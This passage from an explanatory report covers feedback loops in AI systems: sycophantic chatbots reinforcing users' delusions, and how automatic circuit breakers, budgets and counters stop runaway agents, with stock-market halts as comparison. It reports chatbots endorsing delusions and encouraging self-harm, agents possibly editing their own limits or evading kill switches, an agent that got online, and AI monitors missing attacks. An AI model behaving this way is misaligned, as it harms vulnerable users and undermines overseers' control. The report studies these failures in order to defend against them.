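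The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. Escalation by the user raised the main judge's scores for accepting human traits and for attachment in all eight. When the user escalated in all three ways at once, six models scored significantly higher overall than in the comparison conversations. Models from the same company scored similarly, which suggests that training choices matter more than size.

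The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The two judges disagreed in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, including 7 where they disagreed about the direction of the effect. But both judges ranked the models in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single score.

Scoring each turn matters because a conversation's average score can hide a spiral. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns and found that some conversations with nearly the same average score developed very differently. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface that most researchers use as it did in the ChatGPT app. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. Tests should therefore use the product that people use, including its stored memory.

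Models have more trouble responding to signs of risk that emerge gradually than to obvious ones. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) placed cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in everyday conversations of 21 turns. Claude Opus 5 did best of six models, but fell short of the standard in 13% of conversations when the cues were spread out. Results look worse in longer and more hostile tests. In *DistressBench* (2026), which ran conversations of about 40 exchanges, 18 of 20 conversations with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite contained at least one violation, most often sycophantic engagement.

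Most of these tests measure a, the user's effect on the chatbot. The simulated user in CoMPASS has instructions to keep escalating even when the chatbot pushes back, so a good reply can't calm it down. Measuring b, the chatbot's effect on the user, requires a simulated user whose behaviour can change in response to the chatbot. *SimAI* (2026) attempts this with 42 simulated users whose behaviour evolves according to a psychological model, so its estimate of b can only be as accurate as that model.

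A company could measure b in consenting users by randomly varying something harmless, such as the amount of praise in a reply, and checking whether the user's next message expresses more certainty. This is the same idea as adding noise to a live predictor. Mehta and colleagues rightly consider it unethical to provoke real delusional episodes for research, so the experiment would have to use everyday opinions.

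### Break reminders

The simplest intervention in use is a reminder to take a break. ChatGPT began showing one on 4 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). OpenAI describes the trigger only as "long sessions" and gives no threshold. According to Windows Report's *ChatGPT Will Now Ask You to Take Breaks in Long Conversations*, users see a pop-up question about whether it is a good time for a break and must dismiss it to continue.

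According to New York Times reporting carried by the MIT Media Lab, the idea came from research in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Session length is a rough trigger, since a student revising for an exam may chat for hours, while a short conversation each night can reinforce a delusion for weeks.

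OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any measurement of the reminders' effects. Fortune reports that in October 2025 the company announced a 65% reduction in replies that fell short of its mental health standards. That figure concerns the model's replies after several changes, so it isn't evidence that users took breaks or felt better.

The pop-up is also likely to have a weak effect, because dismissing it returns the user to the same conversation, with every earlier endorsement still in the history. A pause helps only if something happens during it, such as sleep or a talk with a friend who disagrees.

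### Switching to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would route some conversations to a reasoning model when the system detected signs of acute distress. That trigger could miss many delusional spirals, because a user who believes they have made a historic discovery may be delighted rather than distressed. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* recorded grandiose delusions 1.7 times as often as paranoid ones.

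No published study seems to measure how this switch affects users, but *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing its effect on replies. Other models wrote the next reply to each of 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 users who reported harm. In the relevant excerpts, 86.2% of the original chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's.

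Part of that drop arises because the researchers chose excerpts from conversations that had gone badly. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored only 50.3% when they ran it again. Comparing 50.3% with 15.6% is fairer and still shows a large improvement. Scores vary greatly between models, and a version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. Extra reasoning had no clear effect on GPT-5.4.

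A new model that takes over a conversation also receives the earlier messages. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Switching models would probably work better if the new model received a short, neutral summary instead of the full conversation. The study doesn't show whether users would calm down, because the researchers never sent the new replies to anyone.

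### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer app. Claude could do this if a user persisted with abuse or harmful requests after repeated attempts to redirect them, or if the user asked to end the chat. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution for the model's possible welfare, and instructed Claude not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The feature was therefore not designed to stop delusional spirals, and there appears to be no published evidence of its effect on them.

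Ending a conversation cuts the path through the chatbot's earlier replies, which was the strongest path in the chat logs. But users could start a new chat at once, and stored memory or the users themselves can restore the path. One person in the logs asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another.

An abrupt stop may also hurt someone in distress. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that when a chatbot encourages someone to confide in it and then suddenly refuses to continue, the person can lose support when they most need it. The argument is conceptual, but the chat logs make it more credible. Many users feared the company would erase "their" chatbot, and one who believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened its employees. For such a user, a sudden ending could seem to confirm the delusion.

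Continuing the conversation is also dangerous. In the same logs, chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of messages expressing suicidal thoughts. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* proposes a guided ending that acknowledges the person's feelings and helps them move to other support. This seems better than simply refusing to continue, although nobody has yet shown that it leads more people to seek help.

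Another option is to stop the reinforcement but keep the conversation open. The software could remove the chatbot's endorsements of the user's belief from the history the model reads, while the model continues to respond to the user's fear or loneliness. The model need not argue about the belief, and Mehta and colleagues note that directly contradicting a delusion often fails. The user might still notice the change and feel abandoned, so a company would need to test this method with clinicians before using it with people in crisis.

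## How an automatic circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker is a mechanism outside the monitored process that automatically cuts or slows a return path when a set condition is met, and restores it according to a set rule. It can cut the path by removing a chatbot's endorsements from its history, refusing retries or pausing retraining.

A breaker needs a measured signal, a trip condition, an action, a safe state in which the system can wait, and a reset rule. Stummer's brake for medical records has all five. It measures the share of AI-influenced records and pauses retraining at 15%. The current model stays in use until people complete a review, and then retraining can resume. ChatGPT's break reminder has a signal and a trip condition, but its action doesn't interrupt the feedback loop.

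The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* also lists a paper by Andy Zou that uses "circuit breakers" for an unrelated method, which interrupts harmful output inside the model as it generates text.

### Closed, open and half-open

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes the standard design, a program that sits between an application and a service it calls. As with the electrical device it is named after, a closed breaker lets calls through and an open one stops them. While closed, the breaker counts recent failures, resetting the count at regular intervals so that occasional failures don't add up. If failures exceed a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens, immediately rejects every call and starts a timer.

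When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. It closes after a set number of successes in a row, but a single failure opens it again and restarts the timer.

The half-open state is necessary because no calls reach the service while the breaker is open, so there are no results to show whether the service has recovered. Trial calls provide that information without flooding a service that may only be able to handle a few requests at first.

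A breaker should close only after the measure it monitors has fallen well below the level that tripped it. The server in the retry storm example handles 10 requests a second. If a breaker rejected new requests when the queue exceeded 80 and accepted them again when it fell to 80, the queue would hover around 80 and the breaker could switch on and off several times a minute. If the breaker instead waited until the queue fell to 40, the server would need at least four seconds to work through those 40 requests, and the queue would then be well below the 65 to 75 requests at which retries sustain the overload.

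In the standard pattern, the timer and the required run of successes both help keep the breaker from fluctuating between states. Microsoft warns that this can happen if the breaker becomes half-open too quickly, and suggests a timer that starts at a few seconds and grows to minutes if the fault persists. One of Microsoft's programming libraries waits five seconds by default. That suits a brief network fault but not an AI provider that accepts 15 requests a minute, because one trial every five seconds would use 12 of them.

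### A payment service fails

In this invented example, an agent pays suppliers' invoices through an outside payment service. The breaker opens after three failures within a minute and stays open for one minute. It then allows one trial call at a time. Each failed trial doubles the time the breaker stays open, and two successes in a row close it.

| Time | Event | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The payment service stops responding | Closed |
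| 10:00:10, 10:00:25, 10:00:40 | Three calls fail | Opens at 10:00:40 |
| 10:00:55 | The agent tries again and gets an immediate refusal | Open |
| 10:01:40 | One trial call fails | Half-open, then open for two minutes |
| 10:02:30 | The payment service recovers | Open |
| 10:03:40 | A trial call succeeds | Half-open |
| 10:03:50 | A second trial call succeeds | Closed |

The breaker kept the agent waiting for 70 seconds after the service had recovered, which is the price of not testing it constantly.

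If the service had stayed down, the trials would have come 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes after the breaker opened. The developer could set the breaker to stay open and alert a person after the fifth failed trial. By then the service would have received eight calls in total, compared with about 125 from an agent that called every 15 seconds.

Microsoft suggests using a health check, which only reports whether a service is working, as the trial call. The trial call should not be an ordinary payment, because a payment that times out may still have gone through. But a health check can succeed while payments still fail, so the first real payment afterwards should also count as a trial and carry an idempotency key.

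This breaker protects the payment service better than it protects the agent's owner. Each refusal returns to the agent as new input, and the agent may respond by requesting the same payment again. Those requests never reach the payment service, but the owner pays for another model call each time. Microsoft advises programmers to make their retry code stop when a breaker reports a lasting fault. A language model may ignore such a message, as the stuck agents often ignored hints, so the calls to the model need a breaker too.

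The standard breaker also can't detect a loop in which every call succeeds. The booksellers' price updates all worked, and so did the messages between Ash and Flux. Loops like these need a brake that measures something other than failures: a budget, a counter that travels with each request, or a signal based on the system's behaviour.

### Budgets on calls, time and money

A budget works even if the cause of the loop is unknown. It would have stopped the accounting agent whether or not its attempts were identical, provided the software checked the budget before each call, as Churchill recommends. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* suggests billing alarms, but these don't stop a loop by themselves.

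Checking the total before each call isn't enough if agents work in parallel. Suppose 50 agents share a budget of $100 and have spent $98. If all 50 check the total at the same moment, each sees $2 left and starts a call that costs $1.50, which brings the total to $173. To prevent this, the software can reserve the most a call could cost before it starts and return the difference afterwards. With $2 left, one call would then go ahead and the other 49 would wait.

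The reset rule matters as much as the amount. If the $100 renews every night, a loop that nobody repairs costs $3,000 a month.

Budgets miss loops that use few tokens. Ash and Flux used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, which no sensible limit would catch. A budget for each run also misses loops in which every round starts a new run. This could happen with the agent whose actions set off further server alerts. If each alert starts a new run, every run is short and uses few tokens, but the number of runs keeps growing. A budget for the whole fleet would stop the loop, but only after many rounds, and it would also stop unrelated agents.

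### Counters that travel with each request

A counter carried with each request can directly detect a chain of requests that keeps triggering itself. The best-documented case is AWS Lambda, a service that runs a small program, called a function, whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a new message arriving in a queue. If the function writes its result to the same queue, the result triggers the function again. This loop can run up charges and use all of a customer account's capacity for running functions at the same time.

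Lambda prevents this by attaching a count to the event. A sample label from AWS ends in "43e12f0f:5", where the characters before the colon identify the function and the 5 is how many times the same original event has caused it to run. After about 16 runs, Lambda blocks the next one in that chain but doesn't affect the function's other triggers. If the customer has set up a dead-letter queue, which stores messages that a system couldn't process, Lambda sends the blocked event there for inspection. The feature is on by default, and AWS (2026) extended it to all its commercial regions in August.

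Unlike a budget, the count distinguishes a loop from a high volume of orders. A thousand separate orders each start their own chain with a low count, while an order that keeps coming back stops when its count reaches 16.

The count limits how long a chain can get but not how many branches it has. Suppose a function writes two messages each time it runs, and each message carries its own count. The number of runs doubles with every step, so 16 steps allow 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 runs before every branch has stopped. With an average of 1.1 messages per run, the total would be only about 36. A counter therefore works best with a cap on the total number of runs.

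A counter also fails if any part of the path drops the count. Lambda can't currently detect a loop that passes through Amazon's DynamoDB database, or one in which the function uses an outdated version of Amazon's software development kit. The count is lost when a loop passes through a person, a public web page or another company's prices.

Lambda can also stop useful loops by mistake. For example, a function might fetch one page of search results, then send itself a message to fetch the next. Lambda would stop it after about 16 pages. The developer can't set a higher limit, but can configure Lambda to allow loops for that function, which also removes the protection against accidental ones.

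After Lambda stops the chain, a queue may keep resending the blocked message, which Lambda rejects each time until the queue's retry limit is reached. The warning email can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, and AWS sends at most one a day for each function. To find out sooner, a developer has to monitor a separate metric that Lambda updates immediately.

The same idea could work for agents that send each other messages. With a limit of 16, the relay between Ash and Flux would have ended after 16 messages instead of running for at least nine days. The software that delivers the messages would have to keep the count, because a language model rewrites the text each time and could easily leave the count out.

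### Breakers tripped by behaviour

The detectors for repeated actions and repeated text can also trip a breaker, and so can more general measurements. The Alan Turing Institute gives the example of a medical AI system that stops recommending diagnoses if its confidence falls below 85%, its error rate exceeds 2% or its answers take too long.

These conditions work for a system that is breaking down, but many feedback loops look healthy by the same measures. When a model repeats a sentence, its confidence rises with every copy. A model that predicts loan defaults can keep a low error rate even when the bank's interest rates cause the defaults it predicts.

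A breaker can also miss slow growth. Suppose it trips when activity is 50% higher than on the same day last week. A loop that grows by 3% a day is never more than 23% above last week's level, yet after 100 days it has grown about 19-fold. If the breaker also compared activity with a fixed baseline, it would catch the loop in about two weeks.

Microsoft notes that machine learning can adjust thresholds to recent traffic, which may reduce false alarms. This is risky for reinforcing loops, because a threshold that follows recent activity can shift until the loop no longer exceeds it. In Microsoft's example, after an overload clears without intervention, it takes a higher error rate to trigger the next alert.

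The table compares the three kinds of brake on loops from earlier examples.

| Loop | Budget for each run | Counter carried with requests | Breaker tripped by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent retries one record | Stops it at the cap | Misses it, since each call starts a new chain | Stops it if the signal is unresolved records |
| Server alerts set off more alerts | Misses it, since each run is short | Stops long chains if alerts carry the count | Stops it if the signal is the number of alerts |
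| Ash and Flux relay messages | Probably misses it | Stops it | Stops it if the signal is messages without progress |
| Booksellers raise prices | Misses it, since updates cost little | Misses it, since a price carries no count | Stops it if the signal is distance from past prices |

The last column looks strongest only because the right signal for each case was chosen in hindsight. A developer who doesn't know which loop to expect should start with a budget, which at least limits the loss.

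### Where the breaker sits and how much it cuts

A limit inside the agent's program can fail when that program fails. If a step hangs, the program may never reach the code that checks the limit, and a crash can reset the count to zero. An agent that can edit files might also change the limit, perhaps because it was blocking the agent's task. The breaker should therefore run as a separate program that the agent can't modify. One option is a sidecar, a small program that runs beside the application and handles its network traffic. Developers can add a breaker this way without changing the application's code.

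A breaker can also cut off an agent's access to the resources it needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the agent's credentials. The company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though Axios reports no test of that claim. An agent that loses only its credentials for outside services can still call its own model, so the breaker must block the model's credentials too.

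Developers also have to decide what happens if the breaker fails. In one design, the monitor grants the agent a lease, which is permission to act for one minute, and keeps renewing it. If the monitor crashes, the lease expires and the agent stops. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security proposed a hardware version in 2024, in which AI chips run only with a valid operating licence. The drawback of leases is that a fault in the monitor can stop every agent at once. Expired leases also prolonged the problems with Amazon's virtual servers in October 2025, after the database had recovered.

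MuleSoft's product lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. The best scope is usually the narrowest that covers the whole return path. That was a single record for the accounting agent, and the channel between the two agents for Ash and Flux, since each could have continued with other work.

A breaker that is too narrow can miss a shared problem. If 100 agents call the same failing service and each has its own breaker with a threshold of three failures, the service receives 300 failing calls before all the breakers open. Their trial calls may also arrive together. A shared breaker with the same threshold would open after three failures, though calls already under way could still fail. But three agents with badly written requests could then cut off the other 97, so a shared breaker should open based on the proportion of calls that fail, not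 the number.

Microsoft describes a similar problem with a database split into several parts. If one breaker covers them all, a fault in one part can block access to the others.

A shared breaker has to store its state where every copy of the program can read it. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* uses a database table that records when the open state expires. The first failed call sets that time, and AWS warns developers not to let later failures postpone it. Otherwise, repeated late failures could keep the breaker open indefinitely.

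### Stopping halfway

Suppose the payment agent reserves the money for each invoice, sends the payment and then marks the invoice as paid. If the breaker stops the agent right after it sends the payment, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the next run may pay it again. The breaker could instead let the agent finish the current invoice, within a deadline of perhaps 30 seconds, and block it from starting another. That would be the wrong choice for an agent that is deleting files, because it would do more damage every second it kept running.

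A log helps in either case. If the software records each step before it starts and again when it finishes, whoever takes over can see where the run stopped. They may still have to check with the payment service whether the last payment arrived.

Stopping can be unsafe. A robotaxi that stops at a dark intersection blocks the road, so the breaker must still let it reach a parking space. An application can often fall back on stored or default answers and tell users that some data are temporarily unavailable, as in Microsoft's database example. This can be dangerous for an agent, which might pay invoices based on yesterday's bank balance. The stored answer should at least carry its date, and the breaker should block payments that depend on it.

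Microsoft also suggests that an open breaker can record rejected requests and replay them once the service is back. If agents keep retrying, the record could fill with duplicates. If 100 agents each requested a payment every 15 seconds for 31 minutes, the record would hold 12,400 requests, perhaps for only 100 different invoices. Replaying them all at once could overload the service again. The breaker should keep one copy of each payment request, drop those that are no longer needed and release the rest gradually.

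### From slowing to halting

A breaker can restrict a path without cutting it completely. The Turing Institute lists actions ranging from throttling requests and reducing the service to switching to a backup or shutting the system down. A developer could first limit the payment agent to one call a minute, then let it read invoices without paying them, and finally halt it.

Slowing a loop gives people time to respond but often leaves its gain unchanged, so the loop grows just as much but later. An overloaded queue is an exception because slowing new arrivals enough also lowers the gain.

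Each stage therefore needs a deadline after which the next one begins. For example, OpenAI staff have to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. At the accounting agent's rate of spending, 30 minutes would have cost about $25,000, so loops like that one would need a much shorter deadline.

### Why the brake needs drills

A broken breaker looks the same as a working one until something should trip it. An engineer may break it by renaming the metric it reads, or by giving an agent a new credential that the breaker doesn't cover, and the system will still run normally for months.

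Suppose such faults disable a breaker once every two years on average, at random times, and that only drills reveal them. If every fault found is repaired immediately, the breaker is out of order about 2% of the time with monthly drills and about 21% of the time with yearly drills. If nobody tests it, the chance that it is broken after two years is about 63%.

The easiest drill is to force the breaker open by hand. Microsoft recommends a manual override for services with unpredictable recovery times, and in AWS's design an administrator only has to change the expiry time in the table. This tests whether the action works, but not the signal or the trip condition. A full drill runs a test agent that loops on a harmless tool, with its own small budget, and checks whether the breaker stops it automatically.

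An alarm can go off without triggering the automatic stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a September case in which monitoring raised an alert within minutes, but the automatic stop did not fire, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. A drill should therefore measure the time from the start of the loop to the agent's last action, not to the first alert.

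One successful drill is weak evidence that a circuit breaker works if its trip condition depends on a language model's judgement. Axios reports that Anthropic ran an AI monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. The attacks were designed to test the monitor, so accidental loops may be easier to catch, but the variation matters for any such detector. A detector that works 70% of the time has a 70% chance of passing one drill but only about a 3% chance of passing ten in a row.

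The drill should continue until the system is back in normal service, because the reset can fail too. Restarting 100 agents together could trip the breaker again, and the staff on duty may never have restored a system before. The drill should also include healthy work that resembles a loop, such as an agent polling a slow job, to check that the breaker doesn't trip on it.

On 18 September 2026, California's governor signed an order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works, Stan reports. For a company's own agents, checking on a fixed schedule is probably not enough, because a new model can repeat itself at a different rate and a new tool can open a path that the breaker doesn't cover. Each such change calls for another drill.

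## Should the brake trigger without human approval?

A circuit breaker that passes all its drills will still stop healthy work now and then, perhaps at three in the morning with nobody there to object. The argument for letting it do so has four premises:

1. Some loops do serious damage before a person can respond.
2. Simple signals can identify those loops.
3. Stopping the system is safer than letting it continue.
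4. Nobody can easily turn the brake against the system.

Whether each premise is true depends on the system, so the argument can hold for a payment agent but not for a robotaxi. Much of the evidence comes from financial markets. US stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts in 1988. Since then, some halts have been orderly, but one regulator withdrew its halt rule within a week.

### Loops that outrun people

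The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was too fast for the people watching it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report by two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The selling program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

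Much of the volume that afternoon came from fast trading programs that bought contracts and soon sold them again, so high volume didn't indicate plenty of buyers, as it usually does. Marron's *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes regulators' figures showing that between 2:41 and 2:44, fast traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts but reduced their own holdings by only about 2,000. The selling program reacted to the rising volume by selling faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

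This loop's gain is 0.09 times the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells. If the buyer keeps the contract, there is one trade and the gain is 0.09. If the contract changes hands 11 times within the minute, the gain is 0.99, and the program's own sales almost sustain its pace.

Stop orders created a second loop. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, so one sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, described how this happened at 2:45 p.m. on the futures exchange run by his company, CME. Several sellers pushed the E-mini from just under 1,070 points to 1,062, which triggered a stop order for 150 contracts. That order pushed the price to 1,058.25 and triggered another for 150, which pushed it to 1,056. In all, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second.

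CME's software then paused trading for five seconds, as it does when stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. By then, the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. When trading resumed, the price stopped falling and rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

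No person could have approved that pause in time. It is harder to establish whether the pause caused the recovery. Duffy had an interest in praising it, and by his own account buyers were returning at about the moment it began. But individual shares had no such pause and kept falling for minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

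The fund's program also kept running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, continued until 2:51. It therefore sold more than half of its contracts around or after the pause, mostly into a rising market. This suggests the final plunge came from how other traders and programs reacted, not just from the fund's sales.

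People still dispute how much the algorithms were to blame. CME's reply to the regulators, quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), called the fund's orders legitimate and put them at 1.3% of the day's volume, which is a weak defence because the program placed them within 20 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that fast traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. This is evidence that the fast programs didn't malfunction, but not evidence against a loop, since the booksellers' programs also followed their usual rules throughout theirs. The regulators' report drew on an early version of this research, so the two accounts aren't independent.

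There are other explanations besides the fund. A different paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence that the trading that normally keeps prices in separate markets aligned had broken down. The US government later blamed fake orders placed by a single trader, Navinder Sarao. Whichever explanation is right, a person would not have had time to intervene in that half second, and the price movement triggered the pause regardless of its cause.

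People need time to act even when they are ready. During four market-wide halts in March 2020, CME staff had to stop futures trading by hand. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges opened a conference call before each halt. CME still took about a minute to stop trading, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The accounting agent would spend about $830 in a minute, and few companies have staff already on a call and ready to stop it.

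### What an unreliable signal permits

An automatic pause doesn't have to be right every time. The alternative is usually to ask a person, so the benefit of acting automatically is the damage it prevents while that person is deciding. Suppose the person then always judges correctly. Pausing first is worthwhile if

p · r · d > (1 − p) · C

Here p is the share of alarms that are correct, r is the damage a real loop does per minute, d is the number of minutes the person needs, and C is the damage done by interrupting a healthy run for d minutes.

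Only about 14% of the early-warning detector's alarms for reasoning loops were correct when 5% of runs looped. Suppose an equally unreliable detector monitored an agent that could waste $830 a minute, and a person took ten minutes to respond. Pausing the agent without waiting for approval would save money on average if interrupting a healthy run cost less than about $1,350, and ten idle minutes will usually cost far less. If stopping a healthy run instead destroyed $5,000 worth of finished work, at least 38% of alarms would have to be correct for automatic stopping to be worthwhile.

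The result is different for Ash and Flux, whose relay used fewer than five tokens a minute. Waiting ten minutes for a person would have wasted fewer than 50 tokens, so there was no financial reason for the brake to trigger before someone approved it.

The number of alarms can be a bigger problem than the time each one takes to review. If each review takes five minutes, the example fleet's 1,000 false alarms a day under the three-in-a-row rule would take 83 hours to review, while the 10 a day under the five-in-a-row rule would take less than an hour.

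Market-wide halts resemble a spending cap because they depend on the damage (how far an index has fallen) and don't require identifying a loop. They also stop trading when the fall has a real cause, such as a pandemic, and they can miss a fast crash that stays within the limit. Duffy testified that the halts didn't trigger on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, and the rules at that time of day required a 20% fall.

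### Whether a halt calms a market

Under the current US rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close pauses trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall pauses it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. A 7% fall triggered each of the four halts in March 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Second-to-second price swings subsided soon after trading resumed and settled at about the level of other turbulent days that spring. Every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

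This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and nobody can observe the same days without the halts. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, when prices tend to swing most, so some of the calming would probably have happened anyway. The halts gave people time to think but couldn't improve the news about the pandemic, and on those three days the index finished below the level that had triggered the halt, in one case 12% below the previous close.

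*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes an earlier halt that went worse. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow triggered a 30-minute halt in US trading. Prices fell rapidly when the market reopened, and 24 minutes later the Dow's loss reached 550 points, which closed the market for the day.

Chen and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain how a halt can create a reinforcing loop. In the model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy more shares. During a halt, they can't sell to limit their losses, so they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before it begins. Their sales push the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives them more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

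The model starts with a market that has no flaws for a halt to correct, so it is better at showing the harms of a halt than the benefits. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), reports market data that support the model's predictions, including a jump in volatility and trading as a halt approaches. A draft abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) adds that the overall effect on investors can be good or bad, depending on how much of their trading shares risk and how much is irrational speculation.

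In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and after the pause it took only seven minutes to reach 7%. On 7 January the index hit both limits again, and the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) counts just 14 minutes of trading that day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

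The regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). That seems fair. The market might have fallen anyway, and two days of data can't show how much the breaker contributed. But the seven-minute drop is what the magnet effect would predict, and *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility.

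Analysts and investors told Reuters that the two levels were too low and too close together. After the first pause, another fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so each investor had reason to sell at once. The first two US levels are six points apart. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests instead triggering the halt when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level. This weakens the magnet effect in the paper's model, but the evidence is theoretical.

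The magnet effect requires participants who know that a halt is near and would lose something if it stopped them. An agent that keeps opening a missing file has no reason to rush before a halt. A hundred agents that share a nearly exhausted daily budget might, because each can finish its task only if it uses the budget before the others do. Giving every agent its own reserved share would remove that reason.

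Chen and colleagues also warn that regulators will underestimate how often halts will be triggered if they rely on price records from a period without halts. Developers could make the same mistake if they set thresholds from logs recorded with the breaker off and their agents or users behave differently once it is on.

### When stopping is the hazard

A brake on only part of a market can push trading to places where it does more harm. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules. Duffy says orders then went to electronic markets with fewer buyers, which deepened the falls. He was criticising another exchange's rule, but his explanation is plausible. Similarly, if a breaker blocked an agent's main payment service, the agent could switch to a backup with weaker checks.

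Other systems are dangerous when they stop, like the Waymos at San Francisco's dark intersections. Suppose an agent that controls a server room's cooling starts switching the fans on and off every few seconds. Stopping the agent ends the switching but may leave the fans off, and the room could overheat before anyone arrives. The breaker should therefore hand control to an ordinary thermostat. Stopping such a system is safer than letting it continue only if the designer has decided in advance what takes over.

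### Using the brake as a weapon

An attacker can also trigger an automatic brake deliberately. Suppose an online shop's support agent shuts down for 15 minutes whenever it receives ten identical requests within a minute. A competitor could keep it offline all day with 960 messages. Without the brake, answering those messages might have cost the shop a few dollars.

The shop could instead count the agent's own repeated actions, so that identical requests alone wouldn't trip the breaker. An attacker would then have to make the agent loop, which is harder, but researchers have already designed inputs that cause reasoning loops. The breaker could also block only the sender of the repeated requests, but an attacker could get around this by sending one message from each of a thousand accounts.

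Requiring a person to approve every restart makes this attack more damaging. If nobody is on duty for eight hours, ten messages could cause an eight-hour outage instead of a 15-minute one. A shop that wants human approval needs either someone on call or a brake narrow enough to leave other customers unaffected.

Many systems can also stop at once without an attacker. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same payment agent with the same breaker, and a faulty message from a shared supplier trips all of them. Each breaker has worked as designed, but thousands of invoices go unpaid. If the agents then restart at the same moment, they will send their backlogs to the banks all at once, much like a retry storm.

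Simultaneous stops can be orderly if everyone has prepared for them. In March 2020, the US exchanges halted more than 9,000 stocks and other securities and about 900,000 options series, then reopened them through auctions. The industry had tested its halt procedures four times a year, but firms were still unsure at first how the exchanges' procedures differed. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group recommended that key firms take part in at least one test a year and confirm that they can receive the halt messages and resume trading.

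### What European rules require

The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade with algorithms to count how many times a strategy has run. After a preset number of repeats, the system must be "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member".

The rule requires human approval to restart the system but not to stop it. It doesn't set how many repeats trigger the stop, so a firm could choose a number too high to be useful. It also counts all repeats, harmful or not, which makes it simple to apply but likely to interrupt useful strategies if the number is low.

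Besides this throttle, the regulation requires firms to block orders that exceed set prices, sizes or message counts, and to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. They must also know which algorithm sent each order, so that they can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest. Once a year they must test their systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This test is closer to the repeated-event test described earlier than anything in the published agent benchmarks is.

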